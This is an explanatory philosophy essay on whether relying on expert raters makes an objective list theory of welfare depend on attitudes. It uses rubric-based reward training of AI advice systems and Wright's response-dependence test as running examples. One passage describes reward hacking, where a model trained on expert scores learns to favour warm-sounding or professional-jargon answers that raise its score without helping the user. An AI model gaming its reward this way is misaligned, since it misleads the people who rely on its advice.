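# Whether relying on expert judgment makes an objective welfare standard attitude-dependent

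## What does it mean to say that experts make an objective welfare standard depend on attitudes?

In philosophy, a person's welfare, or well-being, is how well their life goes for them, and a benefit is whatever makes it go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes this kind of value from others using the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a good thing about it but isn't good *for* it. Similarly, giving to charity may be morally good whether or not it benefits the giver. Philosophers also set aside things that are good only as a means, such as money that pays for medicine or medicine that restores health, because a theory of welfare is about what is ultimately good for someone.

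Some philosophers hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, benefit people whether or not they want them. People who try to act on such a standard soon need expert judgment, such as a doctor's on health or perhaps a psychologist's on friendship. The standard may then seem to depend on the attitudes of whoever applies it, and so never to have been objective. This worry has recently become practical because AI developers train systems on scores from experts and other raters.

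### Subjective and objective theories

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, draws the main distinction between subjective and objective theories of welfare. On a subjective theory, something is good for you only if you have a pro-attitude towards it (a favourable attitude such as wanting, liking or approving), or would have one under ideal conditions. Objective theorists deny this.

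The standard subjective theory is the desire theory, on which people do well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists found it attractive because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasure and pain can't be observed directly. But people can want the wrong things. The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery, who can stay on as a monk or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other two lives, though one of them might have been better for him. Desire theorists can reply that what counts is what he would want if he knew the facts. A harder case, from the philosopher John Rawls, is a brilliant mathematician who knows all about the alternatives and still wants, more than anything, to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that grass-counting is the best life for such a person. Others take the case as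 a reason to look for a different theory.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, named the main alternative, the objective list theory, which holds that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want the good things or want to avoid the bad ones. His candidates for the good things include knowledge, rational activity, moral goodness, raising children well, developing one's abilities and appreciating true beauty. His candidates for the bad things include deception, betrayal, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity.

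Desire theories and objective list theories can agree about what is good or bad for people in every case and still disagree about why. Suppose that everyone who knew the facts would want not to be deceived. A desire theorist will say that deception is bad for people because they don't want it. As Parfit points out, an objective list theorist will say instead that people don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them. So the dispute is partly about which things benefit people and partly about why those things benefit them, and the problem with experts concerns the second question.

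### Why a list needs judges

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes a list of six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. The names of these goods don't determine how to apply them. For example, the word "friendship" doesn't determine whether a good friend mentions your drinking, or how many cancelled dinners a friendship can survive. Someone who wants to know whether a particular remark will sustain a friendship or wear it down has to consider the remark and the two people, and then judge.

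Judgment also comes in earlier, in working out what friendship and virtue are. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Fletcher grants that the theory can't be completed until they settle it. Fletcher's defence is that everyone is in the same position, since hedonists still need a theory of pleasure and desire theorists still need a theory of desire. Fletcher also leaves open how much each good counts against the others, so a list that contains both friendship and achievement doesn't help someone decide whether to give up evenings with friends to finish a doctorate.

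To decide what belongs on the list in the first place, Fletcher imagines two people with exactly the same goods, gives one of them an additional candidate good, and asks whether that person is now better off. If it seems so, the candidate probably belongs on the list. But the test relies on someone's sense of who is better off. The encyclopedia entry acknowledges that we have only reflective judgment to go on here, whatever our theory of welfare, and that such judgments can be mistaken.

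### Interests as a target for AI

Developers face the same gap when they ask what an AI system should aim at in helping someone. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six candidates. A system that follows instructions literally will give its user what they asked for even when the result is terrible, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. People's intentions can rest on bad information. Their choices are also a poor guide, because people want things that harm them, sometimes want to hurt others, and learn to want little when they have had little. Even someone who was fully informed and reasoned well could prefer to harm themselves.

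The fifth candidate is the person's interests, where the system does "what is best for me, objectively speaking". Gabriel mentions health and security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, which amounts to an objective list. A system with this target would not help people ruin themselves, which Gabriel considers a strong advantage. Gabriel doesn't settle on this candidate, because stealing may be in my interest and an assistant still shouldn't help me steal. The sixth candidate, moral values, is meant to address this problem.

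Gabriel concedes that interests in this sense are "not amenable to direct scientific observation", but researchers can collect data about what people believe contributes to their well-being and about the kinds of things that make human lives go well. Gabriel goes further on moral values, saying that in practice developers would have to align a system with some set of beliefs about value because they cannot align it with value itself. Gabriel allows that these beliefs might reliably track something real.

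*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) notes that well-being can't be observed directly, so researchers use proxies such as questionnaires or household income. Proxies that are easy to measure often track well-being badly, and income is the usual example. Gabriel and colleagues ask who should decide what goes on an objective list, and they want experts in each field to inform the design of assistants.

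Interest in the target has grown since. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should contribute to human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and it includes objective list theories among the accounts of flourishing. People are already asking AI systems how to live. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from distinct users. About 38,000 of the remaining 639,000 were requests for personal guidance, often of the form "Should I…?". About 12% of such requests concerned relationships, according to the University of Michigan's *People Are Asking AI Models for Life Advice*.

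### The critical friend

Suppose one of these users has an old friend who keeps criticising her, and she asks an assistant whether to drop the friend. The assistant drafts two answers. One tells her to end the friendship, because she deserves people who lift her up. The other suggests that she work out which of the criticisms are accurate, and tell the friend which ones hurt. The developer has hired three psychologists to score each answer from 0 to 10 against a list of four goods: health, knowledge, friendship and achievement. Their average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

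| Good | "End the friendship" | "Talk to the friend" |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 6 | 5 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 8 |
| Friendship | 2 | 8 |
| Achievement | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 7 |

The second answer wins if all four goods count equally. If only health counted, the first would win by a point.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected two highly rated human replies and generated two more with the AI models GPT-4o and GPT-5. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice then rated the replies without knowing where they came from. They used seven-point scales for matters such as whether a reply was likely to work and whether it aimed to please more than to be objective. They also ranked the replies for overall effectiveness and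 for likely long-term benefit. The AI replies ranked higher, by a wider margin on long-term benefit. Kumar and colleagues call the raters "experts" but acknowledge that they may not technically be. More importantly, the raters were estimating long-term benefit from the text of a post and a reply, without seeing how anyone's life turned out.

Kumar and colleagues only compared pieces of advice, but a developer can also train a model on scores of this kind. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an older method in which raters say which candidate answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. They think this works well when success is immediately visible, as with code that runs, and badly for life advice, where what a user wants to hear often differs from what serves her. In mathematics, a developer can check each answer against a known solution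 instead of using raters. There is no answer key for the critical friend, so developers use rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria. Experts' rubrics were first used to evaluate AI systems on professional reasoning and other hard tasks, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes their more recent use in training.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula. The reward *r* for an answer *y* to a question *x* is

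r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

where each *c* is a criterion, *s* is the answer's score on that criterion, and *w* is the criterion's weight. With four criteria and a weight of ¼ on each, the formula returns the 4 and the 7 in the table. An optimiser, here a reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the model so that answers earning 7 become more likely and answers earning 4 less so, with a penalty if the model drifts too far from where it started. Training runs through far more drafts than three psychologists could read, so another model commonly does the scoring, either by applying the experts' rubric or by predicting the scores they would give. Whatever does this job is the verifier, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics make training depend strongly on its quality.

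Anderson and colleagues would also like to reward later outcomes, for example by asking users weeks afterwards whether they regret what they did. That would bring in evidence that the psychologists lack. Somebody would still have to decide to ask about regret and how much it should count.

### The argument and its two versions

Put together, these facts suggest an argument against the objectivity of any welfare standard that relies on experts:

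1. A list of goods does not settle which particular acts or answers provide those goods.
2. Experts settle this, case by case, by judging.
3. A judgment is an attitude of the person who makes it.
4. So what counts as a benefit under the list depends on the attitudes of experts.

Each step has some plausibility. The user can't work out what to do about her friend from the word "friendship" alone. The psychologists supply the missing verdict, and that verdict is an attitude if "attitude" covers beliefs as well as likings. If the conclusion follows, it is awkward for objective list theorists. They wanted a standard that didn't depend on what people happen to want, so that the grass-counter could be wrong about the best life and the user could be wrong about her friend. Their standard would still be independent of the user's attitudes, but it would depend on those of three psychologists she doesn't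 know.

But the conclusion could mean either of two things. On the constitution version, it is about benefit itself, and the psychologists' scores would be part of what makes talking to the friend better for the user than dropping the friend. If the three psychologists had scored the answers the other way round, dropping the friend would have been better for the user, even with nothing else changed in her life or the friend's. On this version, as on the desire theory, things are good for the user because of someone's attitudes toward them, but the attitudes are the psychologists' judgments rather than the user's own desires.

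The practical version of the claim is that a system trained only on expert verdicts ends up pursuing favourable verdicts, whatever benefit actually is. Whether this friendship is good for the user may be a fact that doesn't depend on any psychologist's opinion, but that fact can affect the optimiser only through the psychologists' scores. If they tend to give higher scores to answers that sound warm or use their profession's vocabulary, training will favour those features too, whether or not they benefit the user. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to track.

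The two versions are in tension, though they are easy to confuse because both start from the same three psychologists. If the psychologists' verdicts made things beneficial, a system that sought their favorable verdicts would be seeking the user's good, and there would be no reason to worry. The practical version worries only someone who thinks an answer can win all three psychologists' approval and still be bad for the user.

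## Whose attitudes would the standard depend on, and which kind?

According to the constitution version of the argument, talking to the friend is better for the user partly because three psychologists judged that it was. This conflates who holds the attitude, what kind of attitude it is, and how benefit depends on it, all of which can vary independently.

### The beneficiary's attitudes and other people's

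Subjective theories make what benefits a person depend on that person's own attitudes. Sobel (1997), in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, quotes two definitions by L. W. Sumner, a prominent defender of subjective theories. A theory is subjective on the first definition if it makes welfare depend at least partly on "some attitude or concern on the part of the welfare subject". It is subjective on the second if nothing can benefit a person unless they have a favourable attitude towards it. Any theory that isn't subjective counts as objective.

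Sumner treats the two definitions as equivalent, but Sobel shows that they aren't. A sensible objectivist will admit that which flavour of ice cream is better for you depends partly on which you prefer, but might also say that living in a seriously unequal relationship is bad for you whatever you feel about it. This combination of claims is subjective on the first definition and objective on the second. Sobel prefers the second because it better separates the people who actually disagree.

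A standard fixed by three psychologists would be objective on both definitions, because none of the psychologists is the user. Talking to her friend would be better for her if the psychologists approved of it, even if she hated the idea. But what benefits her would then depend on the psychologists' minds. Sumner doesn't seem to have had such a theory in view, since he also writes that objective theories treat welfare as "entirely mind-independent". So objective list theorists can't answer the constitution version by saying that their theory would still be objective in the textbook sense. They wanted the user's good to be independent of what anyone thinks of it, including the psychologists.

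A theory on which the psychologists' verdicts create benefit would also be odd to want. Many people favour subjective theories because they find it alienating to suppose that something could be good for a person who does not care about it. This theory allows that too, and it gives up the independence from attitudes that might have compensated for it.

The user's own attitudes can matter on an objective list too. Fletcher points out that whether someone *has* a certain good can depend on their pro-attitudes. Friendship consists partly of affection, so if the user stopped caring about her friend, the friendship would be gone and the psychologists ought to lower their 8. While the friendship lasts, though, it is good for her even if she wishes she didn't have it. Fletcher gives the similar case of an ascetic who fears that pleasure will corrupt his soul. Hedonists say any pleasure he feels is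 good for him anyway.

Fletcher adds that there will be "many different ways" for a theory to make well-being depend on attitudes or not, but leaves the others unexplored. Another way would be to make well-being depend on a third party's verdict. The fact that friendship involves the user's affection doesn't imply that kind of dependence.

### Beliefs and desires

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes subjective theories as grounding welfare in pro-attitudes that can't be true or false. If you love the taste of pineapple, you aren't right or wrong about any fact. An expert's judgment is a belief, which can be true or false. A psychologist who gives the second answer an 8 for friendship believes that the conversation will probably help the friendship, and he may be wrong. He can believe this even if he dislikes the user and hopes the friendship ends.

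The most recent attempt to distinguish subjective from objective theories, Wall and Sobel's *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (2025), also depends on the kind of attitude. On their account, whether a theory is subjective depends on the role it gives to "warrantless attitudes", roughly those that nothing of objective value calls for. A liking for pineapple can be one of these, but a score is supposed to have grounds. If the psychologist couldn't point to anything in the answer or in the user's life that supported an 8, the developer would have good reason to discard the score.

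The third step of the argument was that a judgment is an attitude of the person who makes it. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy course, warns that "judgment" can mean either the act of judging or what someone judges to be so. The psychologist's act of judging is a state of his mind. He judges that a conversation would help a friendship between two other people. The third step is true of his act of judging, but the argument's conclusion is about what he judges, which is whether the conversation would benefit the user.

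If the psychologists' preferences, rather than their beliefs, determined what benefits the user, the standard would face a familiar problem for desire theories. Sobel imagines preferring, for moral reasons, the survival of ten thousand acres of rainforest to an important promotion for himself. The promotion could still be better for him. Similarly, a psychologist might prefer the second answer because he feels sorry for the friend. Asking him what he believes about the user's welfare helps keep his sympathies from affecting the score.

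Still, the difference between beliefs and desires doesn't refute the constitution version, because on some theories a judgment does constitute welfare. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant discusses the view that your life goes well to the extent that you judge it to be going well. Such a judgment is closer to a belief than to a desire. Plant rejects the view but explains its appeal with the case of an artist who is poor and miserable and would be happier as an accountant, but is convinced that life as a painter is better. It seems presumptuous to say that the artist is wrong, because the life is the artist's own. It wouldn't seem as presumptuous to overrule three psychologists about someone else's life.

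### Discovering, choosing, applying and making true

A standard can need people's attitudes in several ways:

| What the attitudes do | In the example | If the attitudes had been different |
|---|---|---|
| Help people discover the standard | People notice that friends make their lives better | People might have overlooked a benefit |
| Choose the standard for use | The developer picks four goods to score | The assistant would have learned to aim at something else |
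| Apply the standard | The psychologists score the two answers | The other answer might have won |
| Make the standard true | The scores are part of why talking is better for the user | Dropping the friend might have been better for her |

The first three can all affect the user. If the developer had listed only health, the assistant would have learned to give more advice like "End the friendship". Some people would then have lost friends who were good for them. Criticising the developer's choice for that reason makes sense only if the choice didn't determine what was good for those people.

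Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, uses the same distinction to explain how people's desires bear on an objective list. Reichlin treats the fact that nearly everyone wants friends as evidence that friendship is good, because it shows how widely people believe that friendship improves their lives. This would no longer be good evidence if people who made friends were regularly disappointed. A subjectivist makes the stronger claim that desire, in Sobel's words, "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for a person.

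The premises of the argument about experts are that a list doesn't settle particular cases and that experts settle them by judging. These premises concern only the third row of the table. The argument supports the fourth row only with the further premise that there is nothing about the user's life for the psychologists to get right or wrong until they give their verdict.

### Bridges

Without that premise, the argument proves too much. The words "strong enough for a forty-tonne lorry" don't settle whether a particular bridge is strong enough. An engineer has to look at the drawings, the steel and the rust, and then make a judgment, which is an attitude of the engineer. By the same reasoning, the strength of a bridge would depend on the attitudes of engineers, and expert attitudes would also determine whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour or whether Vermeer painted a certain picture. Nobody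 believes this, since a bridge that is too weak will collapse under the lorry even if engineers judged it strong enough.

Someone who likes the original argument can answer that when a bridge falls down, everybody can see that the engineers were wrong, but no comparable event exposes a wrong judgment about welfare. Suppose the user talks to her friend and the friendship continues, strained, for another ten years. No one will ever be able to show that the 8 should have been a 3. Even if they fall out for good, she may be better off, and someone will have to judge whether she is.

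This difference is real, but it concerns how people discover mistakes. If a town demolishes a bridge before any heavy lorry has crossed it, nobody will ever find out whether it would have held one, but it still either would or wouldn't have. People can therefore be mistaken about the bridge even if no collapse ever reveals the mistake.

People's lives do contain some revealing events. Reichlin mentions shy people who never wanted close friends, let someone persuade them to try, and found their lives improved. People hardly notice their health or their political freedom until they lose it. A user who drops her friend and then misses her for a year has learned something the psychologists didn't know.

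But missing someone needs much more interpretation than a fallen bridge does. People also miss partners who treated them badly. Reichlin accepts that such signs can mislead, so weighing them takes further judgment. The evidence about welfare therefore consists largely of attitudes, many of them the beneficiary's own. This makes experts on welfare harder to correct than engineers. It may also encourage the suspicion that there is nothing for them to be right about, which is the premise missing from the argument. Philosophers have defended views that might supply it.

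### If evaluative judgments are pro-attitudes

Expressivists hold that evaluative statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. On this view, saying "Kicking dogs is wrong" expresses something more like a desire than a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a blunt version, on which "Stealing is wrong" amounts to "Stealing: Boo!" If judgments about welfare work the same way, then the psychologist's 8 expresses approval of talking to the friend, and the contrast between an expert's belief and a subjectivist's desire would disappear. Expressivism would also explain why nothing exposes a wrong welfare judgment the way a collapse exposes a wrong judgment about a bridge.

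This is probably the best support philosophy can give the argument. Yet Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, two leading expressivists, deny that things are good or bad because we approve or disapprove of them. They are quasi-realists, meaning they start from expressivism and try to justify talking about morality as other people do. For instance, they want to be able to say that stealing would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it.

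Berker's *Quasi-Dependence* (2020) explains how Blackburn rejects the claim "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it". Blackburn reads it as "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". On his theory, this conditional also expresses an attitude, roughly a willingness to tolerate dog-kicking wherever people don't mind it. He finds that attitude repugnant, so he rejects the claim. He doesn't think there is a neutral place outside ethics from which to ask the question again: "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing".

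An expressivist can treat the psychologists in the same way. For an expressivist, saying that talking is better for the user because the psychologists approve of it expresses a readiness to favour whatever they approve of for her. Anyone with that attitude would switch to favouring the end of the friendship if the scores were reversed, even if nothing else had changed between the user and her friend. Few people who cared about her would have that attitude. So an expressivist can hire the psychologists, regard their scores as pro-attitudes, and still deny that the scores make anything good for the user.

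Critics think this is too easy. Their standard objection, as Berker reports it, is that the sentence about dogs can also be read as a claim *about* ethics, and that expressivists are then committed to it. Sinclair replies in *Free Thinking for Expressivists* (2008) that the only such reading available doesn't commit them to any subjectivism. *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) argues that most of us take the claim that morality is independent of our minds to be a claim about ethics, and that quasi-realists have no plausible explanation of why we would all be making that mistake.

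Berker thinks the problem arises earlier, when Blackburn replaces a "because" with an "if". Suppose that an act is required because it maximises happiness. Then if it weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. But it doesn't maximise happiness *because* it is required. The "if" holds in both directions, but the "because" holds in only one. So Blackburn has explained how to deny the "if" sentence about dogs, but he hasn't yet explained what the "because" sentence means.

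To fill the gap, Berker turns to another use of "because", which gives the basis of an attitude, as in "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar". In this sense, one of the psychologists may approve of the second answer because some of the friend's criticisms are accurate and the user would gain from knowing which, and his own approval is not part of that basis.

Whether or not the repair works, expressivism gives no special reason to worry about experts. If it is true, it applies to all evaluative judgments, including the desire theorist's judgment that getting what you want is good for you and the user's own opinion of her friend. A developer who had users score the answers instead of psychologists would be relying on pro-attitudes just as much.

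### Whose attitudes count for Street

Constructivists, unlike Blackburn, hold that value depends on our evaluative attitudes. The best-known recent version is Sharon Street's. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, the attitudes Street has in mind include desires, approval and disapproval, unreflective tendencies to see something as a point in favour of an action, and judgments about what someone has reason to do. Street doesn't regard these last judgments as beliefs, because they motivate people by their nature. So one can't answer Street by saying that the psychologists only have beliefs about what the user has reason to do.

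Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes Street's definition, on which something is a reason for a person to act if the judgment that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of *that person's* other judgments about reasons. *Applications in Metaethics* illustrates this with a trip to Rome. If I judge that I have conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and a plane is the only way, then from my standpoint I have a reason to board a plane. Suppose instead I judge that *you* have conclusive reason to get to Rome. From my standpoint you have a reason to board a plane, but it doesn't follow that you actually have one. The handout calls that inference "definitely false". Similarly, a psychologist's certainty that the user must save her friendship doesn't by itself give the user a reason to talk to her friend.

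Experts could still help identify a person's reasons if Street were right. In another of the handout's examples, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. When judgments conflict in this way, Street favours the one that is more deeply the person's own, meaning the one that she holds more strongly and that is more central to her other values. Presumably Beth cares more about her life, so she has conclusive reason not to eat the chili, although she believes she has conclusive reason to eat it. The cook who put in the peanuts knows more about Beth's reasons than she does, but the cook's opinion is evidence about those reasons and doesn't create them.

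Street's view is about reasons, and someone could accept it without accepting a similar view of welfare. If it did extend to welfare, it would conflict with objective list theories. Friendship would be good for the user only if something in her own values supported it, and a grass-counter whose values were perfectly consistent might be living well. But this conflict would exist even if there were no psychologists. The extended view would make welfare depend on the beneficiary's attitudes, whereas the argument about experts was supposed to show that the psychologists' attitudes matter.

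### Discovering the list or deciding on it

Experts and philosophers have to draw up a list before they can apply it. If drawing it up means deciding what to value, attitudes might make the standard true.

Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, treats identifying what is good for people as discovery. Like Fletcher, he compares two lives that differ only in some candidate good. If the life with more of it is better, he looks for the best explanation, because the candidate may have brought another good with it. For example, he concludes that significant achievement is good in itself, and not only for the pleasure it gives, because some people achieve something important and never find out. His final list includes pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but not moral goodness or the appreciation of beauty.

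Fletcher, however, includes virtue and leaves out knowledge. He suggests that listing knowledge separately might count the same benefit twice, since in every convincing case the benefit may come from achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue. Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs on the list, because the satisfaction it gives doesn't usually last. Each of them can seem to have listed what he happens to value.

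They do, however, give one another reasons. Hooker and Fletcher can use examples to argue about whether knowledge benefits people only as an achievement or a virtue. Fletcher also calls the results of the test defeasible evidence, which they can be only if there is something for them to be evidence of. Reichlin points out that the lists have a lot in common, and friendship and achievement are on all of them. This last point is weaker than it looks, because philosophers with similar lives would probably write similar lists even if each were only reporting what he values.

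Reichlin also offers a test that relies less on intuition. A good belongs on the list if most people want it most of the time, if those who get it are glad of it even when they hadn't wanted it, if the satisfaction lasts, if people can come to appreciate it after overlooking it, and if they miss it badly when it is gone. Revenge fails the test because the satisfaction soon fades. Researchers could investigate much of this with surveys, so applying the test looks like discovering what is good. But Reichlin also says that the goods on the list are good because they are desirable, and that meeting these conditions is necessary and sufficient for being desirable. It is then hard to see how people's desires and satisfactions could be mere signs of what is good. Reichlin answers that human nature makes friendship fit to be desired and that actual desires only reveal this. If that answer fails,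 benefit will depend on the attitudes of people in general, but still not on those of the three psychologists.

Whichever view is right, the developer decided which four goods to list and left out pleasure and autonomy, perhaps because those are harder to judge from a written answer. Engineers make a similar decision when they set a safety margin. A committee can require a bridge to hold two or three times the expected load, but its vote doesn't change how much a given bridge will hold. Likewise, if Hooker is right about autonomy, an answer that bullies the user into keeping her friend harms her in a way that none of the four scores measures.

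## How can we tell whether a judgment reports a standard or creates it?

If an answer can harm the user in a way that none of the psychologists' scores measures, the scores don't create her good. But someone who thinks they do create it will deny that such a harm is possible, so the example won't persuade them. Philosophers still frame this disagreement using a question from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro says that pious acts are the ones all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love those acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. For benefit, the question is whether good judges approve of talking to the friend because it benefits the user, or whether it benefits her because they approve.

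Euthyphro agrees with Socrates that the gods love pious acts because they are pious. He can't also say that the acts are pious because the gods love them, since the love and the piety would then explain each other, which is circular. In the same way, a psychologist who approves of talking to the friend because it will do the user good can't also hold that it will do the user good because he approves.

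### Why a perfect record would not settle it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* points out that Socrates and Euthyphro both accept that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. But that claim doesn't settle whether the act is pious because the gods love it or the gods love it because it is pious. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this direction of explanation the order of determination.

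If a panel of psychologists had judged ten thousand pieces of advice and been right every time, their record wouldn't show whether they were reporting a standard or helping to create it. Another ten thousand correct verdicts wouldn't help. Weather forecasters could have the same perfect record about rain because they have good instruments, and fashion editors could have it about which coats will be fashionable, partly because people copy what they recommend. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of course notes, gives being fashionable, humorous or nauseating as plausible examples of qualities that depend on people's responses.

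Mistakes would be more informative, because if the panel sometimes got benefit wrong, its verdicts couldn't be what creates benefit. A defender of the constitution version can reply that only verdicts given in good conditions count, and that the mistaken ones were given in bad conditions, such as when the panel was tired. To assess that reply, we need to know which conditions count as good.

### Wright's test

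Wright's test starts from what he calls a basic equation:

p if and only if anyone in conditions C would judge that p

Here p is a simple claim such as "this tomato is red". The equation needs C because colour-blind people can misjudge a tomato's colour, and so can anyone in the dark. Wright's conditions for colour are ordinary. The object is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the light of noon on a cloudy summer day. The observer has normal eyesight, pays attention, understands the colour word and has no doubt that all these conditions hold.

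Chameleons make trouble for this version. Imagine a red one sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Someone who wants to judge its colour properly turns on the light, and the chameleon turns green. It was red in the dark, yet nobody in good conditions would have judged it red. Wright therefore moves the conditions to the front:

If conditions C hold, then: p if and only if the person in C judges that p

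Judging welfare can also change the situation being judged. A careful psychologist might interview the user about her friend, and an hour spent repeating the friend's remarks might leave her angrier. The verdict would then concern a worse friendship than the one she had before the interview. The revised equation applies only after the interview and does not determine what was good for her before it.

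An equation like this can be true even if the judgments create nothing, so Wright adds requirements. One is that we must describe the conditions C in substantial terms, without assuming any facts of the kind that the judgments are supposed to create. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, gives an example that fails this requirement. Let C be "conditions conducive to correctly judging shape by sight", and let the observers be people who can accurately identify shapes by sight. Then a thing is certain to be square if and only if it would look square to those people in those conditions. But this is certain only because the description guarantees that they succeed, and it would be just as certain if shapes had nothing to do with observers. Philosophers call this kind of description "whatever-it-takes".

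Wright also requires that the equation be knowable a priori, meaning that anyone who understands it can work out that it is true without research. According to the course notes, this matters because if only experience could tell us that careful judgments about something match the facts, we could imagine finding that they didn't, and we would then be imagining facts that don't depend on the judgments.

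According to Wright, colour meets both requirements. We can describe daylight and normal eyesight without saying what colour anything is, and anyone who understands "red" knows that red things look red in daylight to people with normal eyesight.

Unlike colour, shape fails Wright's test. To see whether an object is pear-shaped, you have to look at it from several sides, and it has to keep its shape while you do. If C, the set of conditions for judging well, includes that requirement, it assumes that the object has a shape before anyone has judged it. Wright suggests avoiding this problem by having several observers look from different sides at the same moment. The requirement that the link between best judgment and truth be a priori is harder to meet, because people can also measure shapes. If a careful observer thinks a tile is square but a ruler shows that one side is much longer, we trust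 the ruler. Careful looking usually agrees with careful measuring, but people know this from experience, not just from understanding the word "square". Wright concludes that our best judgments determine which things are red but only track which things are square. Colour still isn't a matter of opinion on his view, since someone who calls a red tomato brown at midnight is wrong.

Meeting these requirements isn't enough to show that judgments create the facts. The encyclopedia gives the example of pain. Anyone who has the concept is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, and we can know this a priori. Yet the two match because she can't fail to notice her pain, not because her judgment creates it. So Wright adds that there must be no better explanation of the match than that the judgments create the facts. If there were an infallible psychologist, her judgments might always be right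 only because she was extremely perceptive.

### Who counts as a competent expert?

Now let p be "talking to the friend would benefit her", and let C be the condition that a competent expert has read her message and both answers and thought about them carefully. The resulting equation sounds right, because it is hard to see how talking could benefit her if such an expert would deny it.

But "competent" is ambiguous in the same way as "normal". Wright's *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* considers the claim that a thing is red if and only if normal observers would see it as red in normal circumstances. "Normal observers" could mean people whose eyes work as most people's do, in which case a tomato is red because of how most of us respond to it. It could also mean people with nothing wrong with their capacity to detect red. In that case the tomato is red independently of their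 responses, and they count as normal because they can detect its colour.

If we define a competent expert as someone who is good at telling what benefits people, then it is certain but uninformative that something benefits people exactly when a competent expert would judge that it does. Wright found the same problem when he considered whether a remark by a man called Jones was culpably insensitive. He requires the judge to examine Jones's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no mistake of fact or logic, overlook nothing morally relevant, and be "morally-suitable", with the right principles or sensibilities. But deciding who is morally suitable takes a moral judgment. Colour judgments don't have this problem, because an optician can check someone's eyes without having a view on whether a tomato is red.

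A developer who hires psychologists for their good sense about friendship is in Wright's position. This is a sensible way to hire, but to recognise that good sense, the developer needs some idea of which friendships are good for people. The psychologists' scores can't have created that standard, because the developer used it to choose the psychologists.

Alternatively, a competent expert might be someone with credentials such as a licence, ten years in practice and no complaints on file. This description assumes nothing about what benefits the user, but the equation is no longer knowable a priori. Someone could fully understand what it is for advice to benefit a person and still wonder whether licensed psychologists give good advice. Finding out would take research, which might show that they don't. For example, it might be fashionable among psychologists to tell people to drop friends who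 criticise them, so that every psychologist with these credentials gave "End the friendship" an 8. Credentials are useful because they usually go with good judgment, but people have to learn that from experience.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. The developer first uses "competent" to mean credentialed, which makes the equation informative. When a licensed psychologist then recommends something foolish, the developer says the psychologist can't really have been competent, which protects the equation from the counterexample. No single meaning of "competent" makes the equation both informative and certain.

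### What else could go in C?

A defender of judgment-dependence can specify the judge more fully than as "a competent expert", for example by listing qualities that we can describe without mentioning welfare. The judge might know every ordinary fact about the user and her friend, reason without mistakes, vividly imagine her life with and without the friend, and have nothing to gain from either. The judges that Hume and Mill imagined are partly like this. This description is substantive, but it seems to leave room for error. Two judges could meet it and still disagree about the user because one of them cares far more about achievement than friendship. If C also requires the judge to weigh the goods properly, the problem of the morally suitable judge returns. If it doesn't, we can imagine a clear-headed, well-informed judge who is wrong about her, so the equation isn't knowable a priori.

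The defender could also follow the colour case more closely, and treat as correct whatever most people would say about the user in ordinary circumstances. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) notes that a full account has to specify whose responses count and in what conditions. According to *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, philosophers who give such accounts of moral and other normative facts rarely count all our actual responses, and instead privilege some of them. It is hard to say why certain people's responses about welfare deserve this privilege. The defender can't give the natural explanation, that those people are more likely to be right, because on this account being right consists in agreeing with them.

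Wright weakens the test for intentions. You intend to go shopping if and only if you judge that you do, provided you aren't deceiving yourself. That proviso looks like another whatever-it-takes condition, so Wright removes it from C and argues that we may presume people are right about their own intentions unless there is evidence of self-deception. A defender could ask for the same presumption in favour of experts. But we take people's word about what they intend without a track record, and we need one before we take a stranger's word about someone else's friendship. The presumption would better suit the user's judgments about her own life, but a standard that those judgments created would be subjective. The weakened test may also be too weak. Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, argues that Wright's defence of the claim about intention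 would make shape judgment-dependent too.

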